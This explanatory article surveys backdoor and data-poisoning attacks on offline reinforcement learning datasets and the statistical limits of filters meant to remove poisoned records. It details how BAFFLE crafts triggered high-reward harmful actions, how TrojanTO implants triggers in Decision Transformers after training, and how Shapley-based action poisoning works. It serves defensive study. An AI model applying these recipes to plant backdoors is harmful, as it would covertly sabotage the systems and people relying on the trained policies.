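# Filtering poisoned trajectories from offline reinforcement learning datasets before training

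## Offline datasets, backdoors and the task of a filter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by taking actions and receiving numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action and is now usually a neural network. In online reinforcement learning, the usual form, the program gathers its own experience as it trains. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded experience. This suits tasks where trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous, and it lets many groups train on data that one group recorded.

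Training on an offline dataset gives whoever writes the records some influence over policies they will never see. Someone who edits part of the data can make a policy trained on it work normally until a chosen pattern appears in its observations, and then fail. One response is to try to find and delete the edited records before training. How hard this is depends a good deal on what the records contain.

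### A walking robot's records

Walker2D is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a plane and earns reward for walking forward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, which covers the current version of the simulator, each observation consists of 17 numbers: eight heights and angles and nine velocities. An action is a set of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge in the legs. With the default settings, the reward for a step is

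reward = 1 (while upright) + forward speed − 0.001 × ‖action‖²

where the last term is a small charge for large torques. A run lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time, unless the torso leaves a permitted range of heights or tilts by more than one radian, in which case the run stops there.

A transition consists of the state *s*, action *a*, reward *r* and next state *s′* for one step. Strictly, a state is everything that determines what happens next and an observation is what the policy receives, but the difference hardly matters for the Walker2D robot. A Walker2D transition contains 41 numbers. The files listed in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue store an observation, an action and a reward for each step, with flags for the first and last steps of a run. The next state is the observation in the following row. Some files also store the log-probability that the recording policy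 gave to the action, and that policy's weights. An edited action would not match the stored log-probability, but this is a weak check because an attacker who has the weights can recompute it.

A trajectory, or episode, is the ordered sequence of transitions from one run, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted sum, which multiplies the reward at step *t* by γ^*t* for some γ just below 1, but "return" here means the plain sum. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) lists 1,000 trajectories recorded from a fully trained Walker2D policy, with an average return of about 4,921. Nearly all of them ran the full 1,000 steps, so the robot earned about 4.9 per step, of which 1 was for staying upright and the rest was for moving at nearly four metres per second.

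### Why the data mix good and bad behaviour

A dataset's behaviour policy is the policy, person or mix of policies that produced it. Most of the experiments on poisoned data discussed here use recordings from D4RL, a public benchmark. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) labels its robot datasets by how skilled the behaviour policy was. To make a "medium" dataset, Fu, Nachum and colleagues trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC, a standard online algorithm), stopped early and recorded a million transitions from the partially trained policy. A "medium-expert" dataset mixes equal amounts of expert and suboptimal data, about two million transitions in all.

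"Medium" has no exact meaning beyond that recipe. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it at about a third of expert performance, and *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* at about half. The 50–50 split in medium-expert data also counts transitions rather than trajectories. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 1,191 trajectories for the second version of Walker2D's medium data and 2,191 for medium-expert, so roughly 54% of the trajectories in the mixture come from the weaker policy, which falls over more often and so has shorter runs.

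Fu and colleagues included mixtures so that the benchmark would resemble data collected in practice, which may come from human demonstrators, hand-written controllers and logs of users doing unrelated things. Trajectories can vary widely within a single dataset, even when none of them are poisoned. "Medium-replay" data contain everything a policy did while it was learning to reach the medium level. For Walker2D, that means 1,093 trajectories with an average return of 683 and a best return of 4,132. The average trajectory lasts about 276 steps, so at least seven in ten must have ended before the time limit.

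The poor part of a mixture can still be useful. An offline algorithm can join good stretches of different trajectories, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. In their tests, algorithms trained on suboptimal robot data often outperformed the policy that had collected it. Researchers still train on these mixtures. For example, *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses both the medium and the medium-expert sets for Walker2D.

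### Five training algorithms

Five offline algorithms come up repeatedly below. All except behavioural cloning estimate Q-values, the expected return after taking a given action in a given state. These estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from the dataset, and a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

- Behavioural cloning trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. It ignores the rewards.
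- CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down the Q-values of actions that the data do not support, so that the policy rarely selects them.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates values from recorded actions only. It then imitates those actions, with more weight on the ones that did better than expected.
- BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) fits a generative model to the recorded actions, draws candidates from that model and chooses among them by Q-value.
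- TD3+BC takes TD3, an online algorithm, and adds a penalty for departing from the recorded action.

CQL, IQL and BCQ are the conservative algorithms in what follows: they penalise or avoid actions rarely seen in the data. The choice of algorithm matters a lot on mixed data. Fu and colleagues normalise scores as

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

so that 0 is the level of random actions and 100 that of an expert. In their original runs on Walker2D's medium-expert data, averaged over three random seeds, behavioural cloning scored 6.4 and CQL 111.0. But staying close to the data is no protection against poison as such, because the attacker's records are part of the data.

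### Backdoors and the threat model

A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, give the example of a driving system that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when there is a sticky note on it. They distinguish this from ordinary data poisoning, which lowers a model's overall accuracy, so testing can reveal it. A backdoored model performs normally on clean inputs, so a test set without the trigger cannot expose the backdoor, however large it is. For a walking robot, the trigger might be particular values in a few of the 17 observed numbers.

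The threat model for offline reinforcement learning comes from *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), whose attack is described in the next section. The attacker either supplies the dataset or edits a copy and passes it on. They can rewrite any field of any record without access to the robot or its simulator. They do not control training, so their poison must work with whatever algorithm and network the victim uses. After deployment, they can make the trigger appear. Gao and colleagues list other ways to insert a backdoor, including tampered software libraries, outsourced training and infected pretrained models, and cleaning a dataset protects against none of these.

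The defender has the whole dataset and can compute anything from it, including a trained policy. They do not know the trigger or the poisoning rate, which is the share of transitions or trajectories that the attacker altered and may be zero. Some experiments give the defender more information than this. Gong and colleagues tested a filter that requires a limit on how many records to remove, and they set it at 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records, a number no real defender knows.

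### What a published hash can settle

Before running any statistical test, users can quickly check a dataset's hash, as Gong and colleagues recommend. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the file yields a very different string. The dataset's owner publishes its hash, and users compare it with the hash of the copy they downloaded. A mismatch means that someone changed the file after release or that the download failed. The check is reliable only if users get the published hash from a source the attacker could not also edit.

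A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the owner released. If the owner planted the poison, or unknowingly accepted it from a contributor, the hash was computed from the poisoned file and every user's check will succeed. A smaller problem is that the owner's hash can't verify a converted copy. TensorFlow, for example, distributes the D4RL recordings in its own format, in which a 222 MiB download of Walker2D medium data becomes a 506 MiB dataset.

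Good documentation of origin offers somewhat more assurance than a hash. The Farama Foundation's *Expert* and *Simple* datasets for the same robot each come with a named author, an algorithm, the length of training (25 million and 1.5 million steps, respectively) and a link to the scripts that generated them. Because the robot is simulated, a suspicious user could run the scripts and record fresh data. D4RL also contains demonstrations by human operators, and no script can regenerate those, or recordings of real cars or patients. If such data come from a stranger, the defender has to look for poison in the records themselves.

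### Score, threshold, deletion

A filter does this in three steps. It assigns a score to each record *x* in the dataset *D*, compares the score with a threshold τ, and deletes the records that exceed it. Training then uses what is left:

*D*_kept = { *x* in *D* : score(*x*) ≤ τ }

Some filters compute the score from the data alone, for instance from a transition's distance from its neighbours. Others first train a model on the suspect data and compute the score from the model's activations, the numbers that a hidden layer produces for each input. This approach requires an extra training run, and its results can depend on the algorithm the defender chose for that run.

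Filters also differ in what they delete. Removing single transitions wastes little clean data, and all five algorithms above can train on isolated transitions. But if a file stores the next state only as the next row, the defender must pair up the rows before deleting any. Otherwise the rows on either side of a gap will be read as a transition that never happened. Removing whole trajectories avoids this problem and lets the filter base its score on many steps, but it also discards every clean step in those trajectories.

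Whether a filter should delete single transitions or whole trajectories depends on how the attacker spread the poison. If an attacker alters a random 10% of the transitions in Walker2D's medium dataset, where trajectories average about 840 steps, a typical trajectory contains about 84 altered transitions. The chance that it contains none is 0.9^840, or about 1 in 10^38. Nearly every trajectory is then poisoned, and a filter that deletes poisoned trajectories would have to delete nearly the whole dataset. If the attacker had instead confined the poison to 10% of the trajectories, deleting trajectories would be sensible. A "10% poisoning rate" can describe either case, so the rate always needs a unit.

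### Precision, recall and chance

Two numbers describe how well a filter did, once somebody who knows the truth can check it:

precision = poisoned records flagged / all records flagged

recall = poisoned records flagged / all poisoned records

A filter with low precision discards too many clean records, and one with low recall leaves too many poisoned records in the dataset. Accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures because a filter that flags nothing is still 90% accurate when 10% of the records are poisoned. Some papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

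A filter's precision and recall both need comparing with what random flagging would achieve. If 100,000 of a million transitions are poisoned and 120,000 are flagged at random, about 12,000 of the flagged transitions will be poisoned, which gives a precision of about 10% and a recall of about 12%. On average, the precision of random flagging equals the poisoning rate, and its recall equals the share of records flagged. Deleting the flagged records shrinks the dataset but leaves the poisoning rate among the remaining 880,000 at about 10%.

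Gong and colleagues altered 10% of the transitions in each of their datasets, so flagging transitions at random would give an average precision of 10%. Among other methods, they tested a filter that clusters activations, and averaged its precision across policies trained with nine different algorithms. The average was 10.4% on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot similar to Walker2D, which is about the same as random flagging. On Half-Cheetah, another simulated robot, it was 5.1%, about half the random rate. Results for individual algorithms varied widely around both averages.

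## What attackers write into the dataset

The poisoned records that activation clustering missed came from BAFFLE, an attack by Gong and colleagues. Each one pairs a harmful action with a good reward, so deleting records with poor rewards will not remove it.

### How BAFFLE makes a poisoned record

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to supply a specific bad action and make it attractive when the trigger is present. Gong and colleagues reject the approach, copied from backdoor attacks on image classifiers, of adding the trigger to some states and lowering the rewards recorded there. A low reward discourages the recorded action when the trigger is present, but the policy may choose another good action. Searching the dataset for low-reward actions is not a reliable way to find a bad one, because the data usually come from a reasonably competent policy whose worst actions may not be very harmful.

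BAFFLE therefore works in three steps.

1. The attacker takes an ordinary offline algorithm, reverses its objective so that it minimises return, and trains a failing policy on the clean dataset. On Walker2D the worst such policy had a return of 137, against 3,596 for the best policy trained normally.
2. The attacker picks 10% of the records at random, feeds each state *s* to the failing policy and notes the action *a*_w that it produces.
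3. The attacker writes the trigger δ into the state, substitutes the bad action and sets the reward to *r*_h, the 75th percentile of rewards in the clean dataset.

The edit to each chosen record is

(*s*, *a*, *r*) → (*s* + δ, *a*_w, *r*_h)

In the robot tasks, "+ δ" means overwriting three velocity readings with their median values. In Carla-Lane, a simulated driving task, it means painting a white 4 × 4 pixel patch in the corner of a 48 × 48 image.

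The first step works better offline than online. A robot that learned by trial and error to minimise its return would fall over immediately and never reach the states that come later in a run. A recorded dataset already covers those states, so the failing policy can learn a harmful action for each.

Gong and colleagues also tried adding poisoned records to the dataset instead of replacing clean ones. The trained policies' normal performance differed by 0.9% on average. They chose replacement because a change in the dataset's size might reveal the attack.

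### Why a moderately good reward is enough

Value-based algorithms learn Q-values from targets of roughly this form:

target for Q(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

BAFFLE edits the state, action and reward but not the next state, so a poisoned transition still ends where the original, sensible action led. In the data, the harmful action seems to earn a good reward and leave the robot walking normally. Gong and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the raised reward, but the unchanged next state probably matters at least as much. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the value of the next state can reflect about a hundred steps of future reward, while *r*_h is only somewhat higher than a typical reward for one step.

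Conservative algorithms may even favour the harmful action, since nearly all the records that contain the trigger support it.

Because poisoned transitions have high rewards, filtering out low-reward transitions can increase the poisoning rate. Suppose 100,000 of a million transitions are poisoned, and a user deletes the half with the lowest rewards. About 675,000 clean transitions have rewards below *r*_h, so all 500,000 deleted transitions will be clean. The poisoning rate rises from 10% to 20%.

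As described, BAFFLE gives every poisoned record the same reward and, in the robot tasks, the same three velocity readings. Continuous measurements rarely repeat exactly, so counting duplicate values could expose the poisoned records. To avoid this, an attacker could add a little noise to each record. Gong and colleagues did not add noise to the training records, but they found that noise in the trigger after deployment hardly weakened the backdoor, with the average loss changing from 31.0% to 30.4%. This suggests that the backdoor does not depend on exact values.

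### How much damage BAFFLE does

Gong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the transitions in datasets for four tasks and trained policies with nine algorithms, including the five described above. They measured performance on a scale from the failing policy's return to the best clean policy's return. The table shows the percentage loss on that scale, averaged over the algorithms.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger on about 20 separate steps | Trigger on 20 consecutive steps |
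|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 28.3% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.3% | 12.9% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 3.0% | 14.9% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% | 20.1% | 47.4% |

Without the trigger, performance fell by an average of 3.4% across the four tasks, which a user could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. Higher poisoning rates, up to 40% of transitions, tended to reduce normal performance more and would be easier to notice.

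The trigger did much more damage on consecutive steps than on scattered ones. A robot can often recover from one bad action, but 20 in a row may knock it down, and a fall ends a Walker2D run. Applying the trigger for 20 consecutive steps, or 0.16 seconds of simulated time, cut the CQL policy's average return on Walker2D from 3,507 to 1,656.

When Gong and colleagues showed the trigger every 20 steps, poisoned policies lost 27.4% of their performance on average. Policies trained on clean data lost only 3.3%, so the trigger itself was not the main cause of the drop.

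Every algorithm performed worse with the trigger on 20 consecutive steps. The average loss over the four tasks was 49.5% for CQL, 53.0% for IQL, 56.5% for BCQ, 59.9% for behavioural cloning and 61.9% for TD3+BC. An offline version of SAC had the smallest loss, at 44.0%, but this is weak evidence of resistance because it had learned so little on Half-Cheetah that its return was −300 even without the trigger.

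Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned policies for a tenth of the original training length on the clean records that the poison had replaced. Performance with the trigger improved by 8.1% on Half-Cheetah and by less on the other tasks. This makes it more important to catch the poison before training.

### Real failures marked with a trigger

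A second kind of poison consists of whole episodes in which the trigger appears and the robot then behaves badly. An attacker with a simulator could produce such episodes by switching to a failing policy whenever the trigger appears. An attacker without one could add the trigger to the observations of failed episodes already in the dataset, leaving the actions and rewards unchanged. In either case, the rewards are low because the behaviour really was bad, so checking them would turn up nothing false.

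Gong and colleagues discuss a similar attack, BackdooRL, in which Wang and colleagues use imitation learning to put a backdoor into policies for two-player games. An opponent activates the backdoor with a particular sequence of legal moves. Unlike BAFFLE's attacker, BackdooRL's can collect new trajectories by playing the game. When Gong and colleagues tried inserting a backdoor through imitation learning on Walker2D, normal performance fell by about 43%, so the poisoned policy would have been easy to spot in testing.

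Whether real failures can create a backdoor depends on how the victim's algorithm uses rewards. The predictions below follow from how the algorithms work and are not experimental results.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest case: because it ignores rewards, it can learn a backdoor from either kind of poison.

Value-based methods should do better, since accurate low rewards give the bad actions low Q-values. But a policy can avoid a bad action only if it has a better one to choose, and the offline methods restrict that choice in different ways:

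- If every recorded action near the trigger is bad, most or all of BCQ's candidate actions may be bad too.
- IQL judges actions against an expected result, which is also low if all the recorded actions near the trigger are bad. It may then imitate them with ordinary weight.
- For CQL and TD3+BC, the result depends on how strongly they favour recorded actions and on how well the network applies what it learned from similar states without the trigger.

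Real failures are therefore a weaker attack on value-based methods than BAFFLE's high-reward records, but conservative algorithms are not necessarily immune to them.

The Decision Transformer, the best-known return-conditioned model, predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. It is trained on the true return-to-go, but after deployment the user supplies a high target instead. If the trigger appears only in real failures in the training data, it always comes with a low return-to-go and a bad action. The trigger combined with a high target is then absent from training, so the backdoor may or may not activate. BAFFLE's scattered edits don't provide this protection, because a poisoned step can occur in an otherwise successful trajectory with a high return-to-go.

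In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) inserted backdoors into the Decision Transformer and two related models, and varied the reward attached to the attacker's chosen action. Changing the reward made little difference to how often the backdoor worked or to normal performance, so an attacker targeting these models may gain little from raising rewards. Evidence on these models is limited, and this experiment did not test entire failed episodes with truly low returns.

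### Poisoning the actions that matter most

BAFFLE needs rewards in the dataset, but some recordings have none. Driving logs, for example, may contain only sensor readings and the driver's actions. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only states and actions, plus a small set of expert recordings.

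The attacker first trains a scoring function to distinguish expert actions from others. They then estimate how much each state-action pair contributes to its trajectory, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's total payoff among its members. For pair *i* in a trajectory with set of pairs *N*, it is

φ_*i* = Σ over *C* ⊆ *N* \ {*i*} of [ |*C*|! (|*N*| − |*C*| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × [ *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*) ]

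Here *v*(*C*) is the trajectory's expected total score given the pairs in *C*. The formula averages the change in *v* from adding pair *i* over every order in which the pairs could join the set. Finally, the attacker replaces the actions that have the highest values with harmful ones from a generative model.

On Walker2D's medium-expert data, the attack cut IQL's normalised score from 109.9 to 25.7. Replacing randomly chosen actions cut it only to 62.4, so the choice of records mattered. A comparison method that used rewards to choose records cut the score to 27.1, a difference from the attack's result that is within the reported variation, so the Shapley method's main advantage is that it does not need rewards. He and colleagues do not state a poisoning rate, so it is unclear how many altered records a filter would have to find.

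This attack has no trigger, so it is ordinary data poisoning rather than a backdoor. A filter still cannot rely on low rewards to find the harmful actions. If the dataset contains rewards and the attacker leaves them unchanged, each harmful action keeps the reward that the original, valuable action earned. An attacker can also choose influential records for a backdoor, as *CS-GBA* (Zhao, 2026) does with "critical samples".

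### Backdoors added after training

In the main attack from Dai and colleagues' paper, the attacker takes a finished return-conditioned model, trains it a little further and passes it on, without touching the victim's dataset. The attacker needs about ten trajectories, which they can collect by running the model as if to test it.

The attacker keeps only the longer trajectories, assuming these show more successful behaviour. They then copy each training batch and add the trigger to one randomly chosen transition in the copy. One part of the training objective rewards the attacker's target action in the poisoned copy, and the other preserves normal behaviour in the original batch. The attacker alternates between adjusting the model's weights and adjusting the trigger values to strengthen the link between trigger and action.

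Across six tasks, three types of model and three target actions, the trigger produced the target action 71.9% of the time on average. An attempt counted as a success only if every component of the action was close to its target. The models kept 91.4% of their normal performance. The success rate averaged 97.9% when the target set every component to its maximum, but 55.0% when the target values increased evenly from one component to the next.

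Dai and colleagues describe ten trajectories as a poisoning rate of 0.3% because their datasets contain 3,318 trajectories on average. This rate is not comparable to BAFFLE's 10% of transitions, since the ten trajectories need not appear in the data that the defender inspects. A filter with perfect precision and recall on the original dataset would therefore leave this backdoor in place. Fine-tuning worked better against this attack than against BAFFLE. In their Half-Cheetah test, further training on ten clean trajectories brought the attack's success rate close to zero, although the trigger still pulled the model's actions towards the target.

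### Scattered steps or whole episodes

Gong and colleagues are inconsistent about whether BAFFLE alters scattered transitions or whole episodes. In their method section and pseudocode, they select individual transitions at random, and they define the poisoning rate as a share of transitions. But in their reply to reviewers, they defend the "random sampling of episodes". The pseudocode is more specific, so BAFFLE probably alters random transitions.

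On that reading, deleting every poisoned trajectory would remove nearly the whole dataset, as in the earlier Walker2D example. Ranking trajectories by their amount of poison would not help much either, because the amounts are so similar. In Half-Cheetah's medium dataset, where all 1,000 trajectories last 1,000 steps, each has 100 altered steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so almost every trajectory will have between 70 and 130.

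In datasets with runs of varying length, the trajectories without poison will mostly be short. A run that ends after 20 steps has about a 12% chance of containing no poison, so a filter that keeps only clean trajectories would keep mainly runs that failed early. Deleting every poisoned trajectory becomes practical only at much lower poisoning rates. If the attacker alters 0.1% of transitions, about 37% of 1,000-step trajectories remain clean, and at 0.01% about 90% do.

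A policy trained on scattered poisoned steps can still respond to a longer trigger. The policies in BAFFLE's robot tasks choose each action from the current observation alone, so if they have learned the bad action from isolated steps, they can repeat it for as long as the trigger lasts.

If BAFFLE instead altered every step of 10% of the trajectories, the poison would be much easier to find. Three velocity readings would stay constant throughout each poisoned trajectory, which would not happen in a moving robot. Noise could hide the exact repetition, but the readings would still vary far too little.

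Concentrated poison may also be less effective against return-conditioned models, because they read several steps at once. If every step in a poisoned training trajectory has the trigger, a brief trigger after deployment appears in an unfamiliar context. Dai and colleagues give this as a reason to poison one transition at a time. But their results for whole-trajectory poisoning are hard to interpret. With 10% of trajectories poisoned and the same target action on Walker2D, they report a success rate of 99.3% in one experiment and zero in another, without enough detail to explain the difference.

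When the poison consists of real failures marked with a trigger, the poisoned steps are concentrated within individual episodes, because bad behaviour takes several steps to play out. Deleting whole trajectories is a sensible response to this kind of poison, as long as the filter can distinguish the attacker's failures from unpoisoned ones.

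## Why poisoned low-reward episodes look like ordinary poor data

Poisoned episodes that are real failures have low returns, so the simplest filter deletes every episode whose return is below some threshold. This filter works less well the more often clean episodes fail, and in a mixed-quality dataset they fail often and in much the same ways as poisoned ones.

### How clean episodes fail

Robots that are still learning fall over and bump into things. *Learning From Failures* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes early training as dominated by episodes that end prematurely with little reward. A replay dataset keeps all of these episodes. The counts in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* illustrate this for Hopper, the one-legged robot. The last column below is total reward divided by total steps.

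| Hopper dataset | Average length (steps) | Average return | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 973 | 3,511 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 457 | 1,422 | 3.1 |
| Medium-replay | 197 | 467 | 2.4 |

The medium policy earned 86% as much as the expert per step but only 40% as much per episode, so most of the gap in return comes from falling sooner. A failure caused by an attacker's trigger would look similar, with a few bad actions, a fall and a short episode. Return and length therefore can't distinguish a poisoned episode from an ordinary poor one, though someone who knew the trigger could look for it just before the fall.

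Triggered failures don't necessarily have low returns compared with the rest of a dataset. The poisoned CQL policy that Gong and colleagues tested on Walker2D still had an average return of 1,656 when the trigger was present for 20 consecutive steps. The average return in the medium-replay data is 683, so such episodes would be above average if an attacker added them.

In some tasks, episodes don't end early because of a fall. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) confirms that every trajectory in Half-Cheetah's medium dataset runs to the time limit. Episode length therefore can't distinguish failures from successes in that dataset, where a failure is a slow or backward run.

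### A base-rate illustration

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 episodes, 100 are poisoned, and all of these have poor returns. Of the 900 clean episodes, 360 also have poor returns. A filter that deletes every episode with poor returns removes all 460, or 46% of the dataset. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is about 22% (100/460).

If only 1% of the episodes are poisoned, the filter deletes 10 poisoned and 396 clean ones. It still removes about 41% of the data, but its precision drops to about 2.5%. If none are poisoned, it deletes 40% of the data with no benefit. The user has no way to tell which case they are in.

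In general, if *p* is the share of episodes that are poisoned and *q* the share of clean episodes that are poor,

precision = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Learning that an episode is poor multiplies the odds that it is poisoned by 1/*q*, where *q* is the fraction of clean episodes that are poor. Here that factor is 2.5. Measuring return more carefully would not change this, because the clean episodes that count as poor really do have low returns. Flagging poor episodes would reach 90% precision only if *q* were about 1.2% when 10% of episodes are poisoned, or about 0.11% when 1% are.

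Assuming perfect recall is also optimistic, because an attacker can trigger the failure late in an episode. A Walker2D expert that earns 4.9 per step and falls at step 800 still has a return of about 3,900, well above the medium dataset's average of 2,852.

### Expert recordings and replay data

Some real datasets have a *q* small enough for the filter to work. Walker2D's expert dataset has 1,000 trajectories and 999,214 steps, 786 short of the maximum of 1,000,000. At most one trajectory can have lasted less than 500 steps, because two would leave the total more than 1,000 steps short. If an attacker replaced ten trajectories with ones that fall before step 500, deleting everything under 500 steps would remove all ten and at most one clean trajectory, for a precision of at least 10/11, or about 91%.

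The same rule fails on the medium-replay data for the same robot. Those 1,093 trajectories contain 302,000 steps, so at most 604 can have reached 500 steps and at least 489 must have stopped sooner. If the attacker replaced 11 trajectories (again about 1%) with early falls, the rule's precision would be about 2% at best.

The expert data are easy to check because they are uniform, but data from a less skilled policy can also be uniform. *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (2022) describes the returns in Half-Cheetah's medium dataset as tightly concentrated, like a normal distribution with a small variance. A run with a very low return would be unusual there, although a few occur in the clean data. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) reports an average return of 4,770 and a minimum of −310.

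In AntMaze, at the opposite extreme, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze and gets a return of 1 if it arrives and 0 otherwise. *Skill Decision Transformer* lists success rates of 1.2%, 12.5% and 20% for three of these datasets. In the first, deleting the failures would leave about 12 of 1,011 episodes. Because nearly every episode there fails, a low return raises the odds that an episode is poisoned by a factor of only about 1.01.

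### What the deleted episodes were worth

A user with data to spare might accept a precision of 22% if the filter removed all the poison. But poor episodes are often useful for training, in two ways.

Poor episodes may contain good stretches, which an offline algorithm can stitch together if the trajectories pass through similar states. *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this explicitly, building better trajectories from pieces of existing ones before training. A filter that deletes low-return trajectories also removes the good stretches they contain.

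Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out how far below the best possible policy each kind of training can end up. Their analysis uses *N* transitions, a finite number of states |*S*|, an effective horizon *H* = 1/(1 − γ) and discounted returns of at most 1. A further number, *C*\*, measures how poorly the data cover good behaviour. It is the smallest number for which the best policy takes no action in any state more than *C*\* times as often as the data do, so *C*\* = 1 means the data came from the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

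behavioural cloning: (*C*\* − 1)*H*/2 + |*S*|*H*/*N*

conservative offline learning: √(*C*\*|*S*|*H*/*N*) + *C*\*|*S*|*H*/*N*

With enough data, the second limit shrinks to zero even if the data are poor, but the first does not, because cloning imitates the bad actions along with the good ones.

The formulas also suggest that deleting poor episodes can help cloning but at best has no effect on conservative methods. Suppose a filter deletes half the dataset, and the deleted half contains nothing the best policy would do. The remaining data cover good behaviour twice as densely, so *C*\* and *N* both halve. The first term for cloning shrinks, but the limit for conservative learning doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio *C*\*/*N*. If the deleted half did contain useful steps, that ratio may rise and make the limit worse. These are worst-case limits, though, and practical algorithms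 that partly imitate the data can behave more like cloning.

Failed episodes can also show a method what to avoid. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes an offline method that uses collisions to mark unsafe regions and successful runs to guide actions. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) reports the effect of adding 8,000 failed attempts to the training data for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block into place. The success rate of behavior cloning fell from 15.1% to 13.6%. A method that learns to predict the effects of actions, then trains a policy on those predictions, rose from 17.3% to 18.5% on average. That gain is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that the failures did not hurt this method.

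Variety in training data can help even when it comes from noise. In a maze task in *DecisionLLM* (2026), models trained on data with random exploratory actions reached a peak return of 220, compared with 150 for models trained on data without them. *DecisionLLM* also argues that data quality matters far more than quantity for imitation-based training, and recommends filtering out low-reward episodes.

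### Training on only the best episodes

Researchers have often tested whether return-based filtering produces better policies. The results are mixed and depend on the dataset as much as on the algorithm.

*Decision Transformer* (2021) tests behavioural cloning on the best 10% of the data, ranked by episode return. On medium-replay data, this raised the normalised score from 27.6 to 70.6 for Hopper and from 36.9 to 70.4 for Walker2D. On medium data, the gains were under three points. On Atari games, where the dataset was a 1% sample of a much larger one, the filter sharply lowered scores, from 85.2 to 2.5 for Pong. According to the paper, finding the best percentage requires testing the resulting policies in the environment, which many users of offline data can't do.

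The result on real robots was less dramatic. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) reports that behavior cloning scored 0.723 when trained on the best half of the pick-and-place recordings, compared with 0.818 when trained on all of them. The scores varied by about 0.2, so filtering may have made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped.

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, made the problem harder by mixing a small share of expert or medium trajectories, from 1% to 50%, into recordings of random actions. Keeping the top 10% by return did not reliably improve on using everything. What worked better was to keep all the trajectories and sample the good ones more often, with weights

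*w*_*i* ∝ exp(*G*_*i* / α)

where *G*_*i* is the trajectory's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly the weights favour high returns. With this scheme, CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and behavioural cloning could reach expert level when only 5% to 10% of the trajectories were good. On 30 ordinary D4RL datasets, weighting did about as well as plain sampling.

Weighting would reduce the influence of poisoned failures without deleting any clean ones, but the poison would stay in the dataset and training would still draw on it occasionally.

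Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, combined random, medium and expert data for four D4RL robots. They calculated each episode's average reward per step and kept only the episodes above the mean of those averages. A second version used discounted rewards. They then trained IQL, TD3+BC and BEAR, an older algorithm that keeps the policy's actions within the range of the recorded ones. The table gives the average unnormalised returns. Ant is a four-legged robot.

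| Algorithm | Filter | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | none | 3,855 | 657 | 177 | 1,755 |
| BEAR | average reward | 3,506 | 5,576 | 234 | 3,106 |
| BEAR | discounted | 2,898 | 7,845 | 109 | 3,355 |
| IQL | none | 4,591 | 7,473 | 2,217 | 4,164 |
| IQL | average reward | 4,695 | 10,155 | 2,101 | 4,278 |
| IQL | discounted | 4,480 | 10,540 | 2,297 | 4,705 |
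| TD3+BC | none | 1,767 | 8,769 | 2,649 | 401 |
| TD3+BC | average reward | 1,616 | 10,566 | 2,937 | 1,355 |
| TD3+BC | discounted | 1,244 | 10,874 | 2,767 | 3,934 |

Chen and colleagues claim consistent improvement on three of the four robots. Their results support this for Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, where every filtered run beat the unfiltered one, sometimes by a huge margin. On Hopper, four of the six filtered runs did better and two did worse. On Ant, five of the six did worse. Still, the gains are large for such a simple rule, and the filtered runs used fewer training steps because the datasets were smaller.

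None of these experiments included a backdoor, so they measure only whether filtering improves normal performance. A policy trained on cleaner data can score thousands of points higher and still respond to a trigger.

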